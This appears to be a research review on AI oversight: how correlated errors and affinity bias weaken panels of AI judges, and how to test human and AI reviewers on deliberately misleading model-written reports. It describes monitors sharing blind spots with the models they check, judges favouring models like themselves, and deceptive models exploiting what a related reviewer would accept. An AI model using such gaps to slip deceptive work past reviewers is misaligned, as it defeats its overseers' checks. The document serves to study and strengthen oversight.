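Nine judges with a correlation of 0.39 are equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges, and adding more judges with the same correlation could never raise that number above 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, whereas nine independent judges would be expected to all be wrong on fewer than one. When the nine were unanimous, they were wrong 9% of the time.

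To find out how much of this was due to hard items, Kohli simulated independent judges with the same error rates as the real ones at each of three difficulty levels. The simulated panel got 94% of the items right, and the real panel got 72%. Difficulty explained only about 7% of the gap. But Kohli measured difficulty by how much people disagreed, and different items may be hard for models.

The correlation was even higher among stronger models. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose the better answer in 400 pairs. The models were right 92% of the time on average, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56. By the two-reviewer formula, two such judges would both be wrong on about 4.8% of pairs, compared with 0.6% if their errors were independent.

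Hossain and colleagues adjusted for difficulty using the errors of weaker models, and the average correlation between the errors of six leading models hardly changed. This adjustment may miss items that are hard only for strong models. Wrong answer keys could also produce the correlation, because good judges will all disagree with a mistaken key. If 3% of the keys were wrong and the judges otherwise made independent errors 5% of the time, the measured correlation would still be about 0.33. Hossain and colleagues found that adding wrong keys made little difference, but they tested this on weaker judges, whose many real errors would hide the effect.

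### When a model judges its own family's work

A judge that would make the same mistake as the author will probably mark it as correct. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers to grade other models, the grader overrated models less accurate than itself, especially those from the grader's company. It also marked down correct answers to questions it had got wrong.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, tested this with nine judges that graded written answers without an answer key. They measured how similar each judge was to the model it graded, after removing the agreement that accuracy alone would produce:

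similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

For example, two independent models that each get 90% of yes-or-no questions right will agree 82% of the time. If they agree 91% of the time instead, their similarity is 0.5. With more than two options, different wrong answers count as disagreement. The full measure also uses the probability that each model gives each option.

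All nine AI judges gave higher scores to models more like themselves, even after Goel and colleagues controlled for those models' accuracy. For instance, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B as correct, compared with 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, even though the smaller Qwen model scored 41% on a multiple-choice version of the questions and the Llama model scored 51%.

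Goel and colleagues call this affinity bias and relate it to earlier findings that models favour their own outputs. But shared mistakes could produce the same result without any preference for a familiar style. Giving the judges the correct answers would help separate these explanations. If a judge still favoured wrong answers from similar models, shared mistakes couldn't be the reason.

These results concern mistakes, and deliberate deception may work differently. When a model makes a false claim because of a gap in its training, a reviewer from the same family probably has the same gap. But if the author model could have recognised the claim as false, the reviewer may recognise it too. A deceptive model might also be unusually good at predicting what a close relative would accept. In Jiang and colleagues' experiment, OpenAI models wrote and reviewed the fabricated papers. The experiment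 had no reviewers from other companies, so it can't show whether using the same company's models made the papers more likely to pass review.

Choosing a reviewer from another model family is still sensible, but the benefit varies. In *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of labels for online shopping, models' errors had an average correlation of 0.53 within families and 0.34 between them. If two reviewers each miss 40% of cases, the lower correlation would reduce the share that both miss from 29% to 24%. Kohli found a smaller difference, 0.44 against 0.39, and the most correlated pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which come from different companies. An operator should therefore measure the overlap on documents with known answers instead of assuming that models from different companies make different errors.

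### Whether mixed panels catch more

Hossain and colleagues also tested whether adding weaker open models to a panel of leading ones would help. The table shows the accuracy of each panel's majority vote on general answers and on answers chosen to test safety.

| Panel | Correlation, general | Majority correct, general | Correlation, safety | Majority correct, safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five open models | 0.20 | 70.5% | 0.29 | 69.0% |
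| GPT, Claude and Grok | 0.56 | 93.3% | 0.60 | 68.0% |
| Those three and three Gemini models | 0.44 | 90.0% | 0.41 | 67.3% |
| All eleven models | 0.19 | 91.5% | 0.25 | 71.3% |

The mixed panel did best on safety, but the three strongest models did best on general answers. With only 300 safety pairs and 400 general ones, gaps of two or three points could be due to chance. A low correlation is also less valuable when it comes from weak judges making random mistakes, because they can outvote better judges.

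Other comparisons gave mixed results on whether a panel beats its best member. The 21 judge configurations in *SynthAVE* were equivalent to only 2.6 independent votes, yet together they outperformed every individual judge. Kohli's panel did about as well as its best judge on one set of sentences (72.0% against 71.8%) and clearly worse on another (77.7% against 84.2%). More complicated ways of combining the votes barely helped. Asking the judges to reason step by step raised the correlation between their errors from 0.39 to 0.46.

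Majority voting may be the wrong rule for catching deception, because it discards any problem that only one reviewer notices. In Litvak's test of planted errors, the systems together found 22 more errors than the best system found alone. A mixed panel can therefore find more, but someone would have to check every system's comments.

Kohli leaves open whether panels that mix people and models would do better. People's errors may overlap less than models' errors do, since Kohli estimates that ten people's labels were worth 4.0 to 5.8 independent votes, which implies a correlation between their errors of only 0.08 to 0.16. Some of that independence may come from carelessness, because random slips rarely coincide. The estimate also compares people only with other people, while the benefit of pairing a person with a model depends on how much the person's errors overlap with the model's.

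If that overlap is small, even a much weaker human reviewer could be useful. Suppose a model misses 30% of deceptions. If a second model also misses 30%, and its errors have a correlation of 0.56 with the first's, both would miss 21%. Pairing the first model with a person who misses 70%, about the share of planted errors that the *BMJ*'s reviewers missed, would also leave 21% undetected if the person's errors were independent of the model's. But the person should reach a verdict before seeing the model's, because an earlier verdict can sway even a reviewer who is able to check the evidence, as Brown and colleagues found with agentic judges.

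## How to test human and AI reviewers on the same deceptions

To test for a shared blind spot, a researcher has to give human and AI reviewers the same deceptive reports and compare how their verdicts change. A few studies have done part of this.

### The closest existing studies

The closest match is a study of spin, which is wording that makes a treatment sound better than the trial's results justify. In *Caught in the Web of Words*, Yun, Zhang and colleagues (2025) reused 30 pairs of abstracts from an experiment that Boutron and colleagues published in 2014. Each pair described a cancer trial with no significant benefit on its main outcomes, in two versions of about the same length, one with spin and one without. In the 2014 experiment, experts rated from 0 to 10 how likely the treatment was to help patients. Yun, Zhang and colleagues asked 22 language models the same question.

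Spin raised the experts' ratings by 0.71 points and every model's ratings by more, even for models that were good at detecting spin when asked about it. When three of the models rated plain-language summaries of the abstracts, they scored the summaries of the spun versions 2.5 to 4.3 points higher.

This is good evidence that people and those models shared a weakness, because the same change moved both in the same direction. But the models are now old, and nobody asked the experts to flag or pass anything, so there are no hit rates to compare. The spun abstracts also included the disappointing results, so a reader could correct for the wording, which isn't possible with an invented result.

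*MedFabric* (Kwok, Qian and colleagues, 2026) tested outright falsehoods. GPT-4o wrote pairs of nearly identical medical answers, with a small factual error in one answer of each pair. Three people with biomedical training judged a sample of 120 pairs and scored 53.3% on a measure where guessing gives about 50%. GPT-4o scored 60.2%. The people had a retrieved passage to check against, and GPT-4o didn't. But the researchers had kept only false answers that fooled an AI judge, which probably made the test harder for models.

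Other studies have people and models judge arguments from the same advocates. In Carro, Mester and colleagues' *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), one copy of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for a true claim about a little-known technology and another copy argued for a false one. Reading the debate raised people's accuracy from 41% to 58%. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, a drop that could be due to chance. The people weren't experts, and the models had much less room to improve.

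A deceptive report is more like a single adviser than a debate, because nobody argues back. In Carro and colleagues' study, people gained nothing from a single adviser. GPT-4o's accuracy fell sharply in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) when a single adviser argued confidently for the wrong answer.

None of these studies separates deception from honest error or varies the review conditions that matter most to auditors and referees.

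### Three versions of one report

A better experiment would start with many model-written reports, each in three versions that differ on a single point. For example, a report might estimate the share of a lender's loans that will go unpaid. The correct estimate, based on the loan records, is 6%.

- **Sound:** the report gives 6%.
- **Honestly mistaken:** the report gives 2%, because the writing model received an outdated table.
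- **Deliberately misleading:** the report gives 2%, because the model had the right records and instructions to make the loans look safe.

The mistaken version shows whether deception itself makes a difference. If reviewers miss the mistaken and misleading reports equally often, they probably just can't tell that 2% is wrong. If they miss the misleading ones more often, something about how those reports present the figure makes the error harder to notice.

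In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) warn that a model told to deceive may only be playing a role, and that a prompt can change what a model treats as true. Role-play is not a serious problem for this experiment, because the researcher supplies the intent to mislead and the reviewer sees the same text either way. But it does mean the experiment couldn't show how well reviewers catch a model that deceives for its own aims.

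The same model should write all three versions, so that reviewers can't pick out the false ones by their style. In an older medical test set, people wrote the true answers and a model wrote the false ones, and a simple classifier told them apart with 80% to 88% accuracy using surface features alone. On Kwok and colleagues' matched pairs, its accuracy was only 31% to 56%.

Specialists with access to the records then need to check every report, because models don't reliably produce the falsehoods researchers ask for. In *Beyond Belief* (2026), an audit of 150 generated items meant to be misleading found that 114 were true, 28 were unverifiable, eight were misleading and none was verifiably false.

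Experts and AI reviewers should get the same instructions and the same form, with space for a verdict, a probability that the report is deliberately misleading, and up to five concerns. The limit stops a model from scoring well by listing 50 possible problems. Each person should see only one version of a report, and each model should judge the versions in separate sessions.

### What would count against a shared blind spot

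The researcher would change one factor at a time and keep everything else the same.

| Factor | What human findings predict | Result against a shared blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| Misleading reports make up 10% or 50% of the set | People flag less readily when deception is rare, as Evans and colleagues found with rare cancers | Rarity raises c for people but not for models |
| A plausible explanation, filler or neither | People flag fewer misleading reports, as most auditors did in Johnson, Jamal and Berryman's study of framing | The explanation lowers only one group's hit rate |
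| A favourable earlier verdict, an unfavourable one or none | Verdicts move towards the earlier one, as auditors' fraud estimates followed an arbitrary number in Joyce and Biddle's study | A favourable verdict makes people miss more but doesn't affect models |
| A prompt about the author's goals or a neutral prompt | People's d' rises, as prompting made the suspicions of Simon's auditors more accurate | The prompt raises d' for people but only changes c for models |
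| The underlying data, an irrelevant file or neither | People miss far less, as Carlisle did with patient data | The data help only one group |

**How common deception is.** For a fair test, the model has to read all its reports in one session, as a person would. If it read each report in a fresh session, finding no effect would not show how it responds to rare deception.

**Explanations.** The sound reports need explanations too. Otherwise a reviewer could learn that reports with explanations are the false ones.

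**Earlier verdicts.** People and models may differ in how they respond to the source of an earlier verdict. In *Do Social Influence Pressures Move LLM Agents?*, Wang (2026) had models estimate a company's reserves in the role of a senior audit associate, then challenged their estimates without any new evidence. Across twelve model settings, the models revised their estimates when the challenge came from the partner in charge, a colleague or a reviewer from another firm, but in most settings not when it came from the client's finance chief. In experiments that Wang reviews, human auditors proposed smaller corrections under client pressure. A hint of a career benefit made the models revise less, and their responses described it as a threat to their independence.

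Wang also tried to push the estimates both up and down. Some models moved only towards the more cautious figure and others moved both ways, so a test with only unfavourable verdicts could be misleading about how a model would respond to a favourable one. However, Wang tested no people. The cases also had no correct answer, so the experiment measured how far estimates moved, not how many errors went undetected.

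**The author's goals.** *Under the Influence* (2026) cites a study that found people consider research less credible when they learn that a private company paid for it. Models may imagine kinder motives than people do, based on *Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue* (2026), which had people and five models rate the motives in the same scenario. A model that can't think of a bad motive will gain little from a prompt to consider the author's goals.

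The neutral prompt matters because almost any added text about deception can shift verdicts. In *Theory-Guided Deception Detection* (2026), models that received material on truth-default theory called more messages truthful, whether or not they were.

**Access to the data.** In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026) had three AI judges check claims with and without the source text. Each judge's average of hit rate and correct pass rate was 57% to 59% without the source, barely better than guessing, and 78% to 80% with it.

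An irrelevant file is a useful control because extra material alone can make a judge complain more. On another set of texts, a plausible but wrong document raised false complaints from 12.4 to 20.9 per sound answer. The researcher could also add a condition in which the author supplies falsified data. A strong model in Kwok and colleagues' study scored 91% with the right passage but about 35% with a wrong one, worse than with no passage.

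### What to measure

The main measures are the hit rate on misleading reports, the false alarm rate on sound ones, and the d' and c calculated from those two rates. The flag rate on mistaken reports should be kept separate, because a reviewer who flags one has correctly noticed a problem, even if nobody meant to deceive.

Accuracy alone can hide the effect the experiment is meant to detect. Suppose a reviewer reads 100 misleading and 100 sound reports without seeing an earlier verdict, then reads a new set of the same size with a favourable earlier verdict on each report.

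| | No earlier verdict | Favourable verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Misleading reports flagged | 60 | 45 |
| Sound reports flagged | 30 | 15 |
| Accuracy | 65% | 65% |
| d' | 0.78 | 0.91 |
| c | 0.14 | 0.58 |

Accuracy is the same in both columns, even though the reviewer misses 15 more deceptions. The reviewer has become more reluctant to flag anything, and this shows up only in c and the two separate rates.

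The researcher should also count how often a reviewer states a concern but approves the report anyway. Pradhan and Goley (2026), in *Trust, but Don't Verify*, ran a similar test on six models that had to combine conflicting estimates from four sources. One source gave its estimate an impossibly narrow margin of error. When Claude Opus 4.5 reviewed only a claim of this kind, about customer retention, it identified the flaw every time. When it had all four sources, it questioned the figure in only 15% of cases, and it still endorsed the source in 65% of those.

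As with o3's concerns in Jiang and colleagues' study, that 65% is hard to interpret without the rate for cases in which Opus raised no question. The sound versions are needed here too, because all six models also criticised every valid claim when asked for a statistical review.

The same comparison helps in judging remedies. Pradhan and Goley gave the models a checklist that named the exact flaws to look for. On a scale from 0 (following the other sources) to 1 (following the suspect one), Opus's reliance on the impossible figures fell by 0.39, but its reliance on valid figures also fell by 0.18. Pradhan and Goley call this blanket scepticism, which seems slightly harsh for Opus because its reliance on the impossible figures fell more. Still, a test without valid figures would have made the checklist look much better than it was.

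### How many reports it would take

Cai and colleagues' AI judges rejected 42.4% of wrong answers without an explanation and 29.7% with a plain one. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall of that size at the usual 5% significance level, an experiment needs this many wrong items in each condition:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

n = 7.84 × (0.244 + 0.209) / 0.127² ≈ 220

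Here p₁ and p₂ are the two rejection rates, 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level, and 0.84 comes from the 80% chance. Cai and colleagues had only 96 wrong answers in their main set, but they showed the same ones in every condition, which removes some of the random variation. If 30% of the verdicts changed between conditions, about 145 repeated items would be enough. Experts would remember a report they had already judged, so an experiment with them needs the full 220.

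Experts' time is the main obstacle. Hobson and colleagues' auditors took about two hours to judge four companies. If each expert reads four reports and half are misleading, 220 misleading reports require 110 experts per condition. If only 10% are misleading, they require 550 experts, and at 1% they require 5,500. Hobson and colleagues gave this need for more experts as one reason for making half of their companies fraudulent.

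Comparing people with models takes even more reports. Suppose an explanation lowers the models' hit rate from 42.4% to 29.7% and leaves people's at 42.4%. Showing that the two groups respond differently would take about 460 misleading reports in each of the four combinations of group and condition. With fewer, a researcher might find a significant effect for models but not for people, and wrongly conclude that the blind spot isn't shared.

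Running one model many times doesn't solve the problem, because its verdicts on the same report are not independent. If a model reviews 22 reports ten times each and its verdicts on the same report have a correlation of 0.8, Kohli's formula for effective votes reduces the 220 verdicts to about 27 independent ones. The real correlation may be high, since Litvak found that running the same model again turned up no additional errors. *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* accounted for this by grouping its results by planted error, and Kapetanovic and colleagues based their margins of error on the number of texts, not verdicts. The same correction applies to several verdicts from one expert.

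### Threats to the result

**Material seen in training.** A model may recognise a famous fraud instead of detecting it. Hobson and colleagues dropped judgments by auditors who already knew about a company's problems, but a model's report of what it knows is less dependable. In *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?* (2026), two open models claimed that sound papers had been retracted, and one answer included an invented retraction notice. Only about 0.1% of answers made such false claims, but a model could also know about a case and not mention it. Using new reports about invented companies avoids most of this problem.

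**Reviewers who suspect a test.** An invitation to a study of deception acts as a warning, and *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025) lists warnings among the triggers of suspicion. Models may also recognise a test from its format. A researcher could hide some of the reports in reviewers' ordinary work, with their employer's agreement, as Evans and colleagues did with mammograms. If an explanation lowers the hit rate about as much in ordinary work as in the announced test, suspicion probably isn't causing the effect.

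Making half of the reports misleading keeps the experiment affordable but encourages reviewers to flag more reports. Their hit rates would therefore be higher than in ordinary work, where deception is rarer. Their d', which measures how well they distinguish misleading reports from honest ones, should carry over better, though some of the face-matching experiments found that it falls when mismatches are rare.

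**Planted faults may be easier to catch than real ones.** Litvak points out that nobody knows how common each kind of error is in real papers, so AI reviewers could be worst at the kinds that matter most. Zubeldia and colleagues planted faults at three levels of severity. Using several levels of difficulty helps, but it doesn't show which level is realistic.

Real frauds would be a useful second set, although good examples are scarce. *THEMIS* (2026) started with 1,432 retracted papers and found only 41 that fitted its definition of fraud. *Retractions Revisited* (2026) used a broader definition and matched 800 fraudulent papers with genuine ones from the same journal and year. For company accounts, *AuditFraudBench* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2026) collected filings from US enforcement cases, with corrected versions where available.

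Models may have read about these real cases, which include only frauds that somebody eventually caught. The invented cases avoid these problems, but their faults may be unrealistic. An effect that appears in both sets would be hard to attribute to either memory or unrealistic faults.
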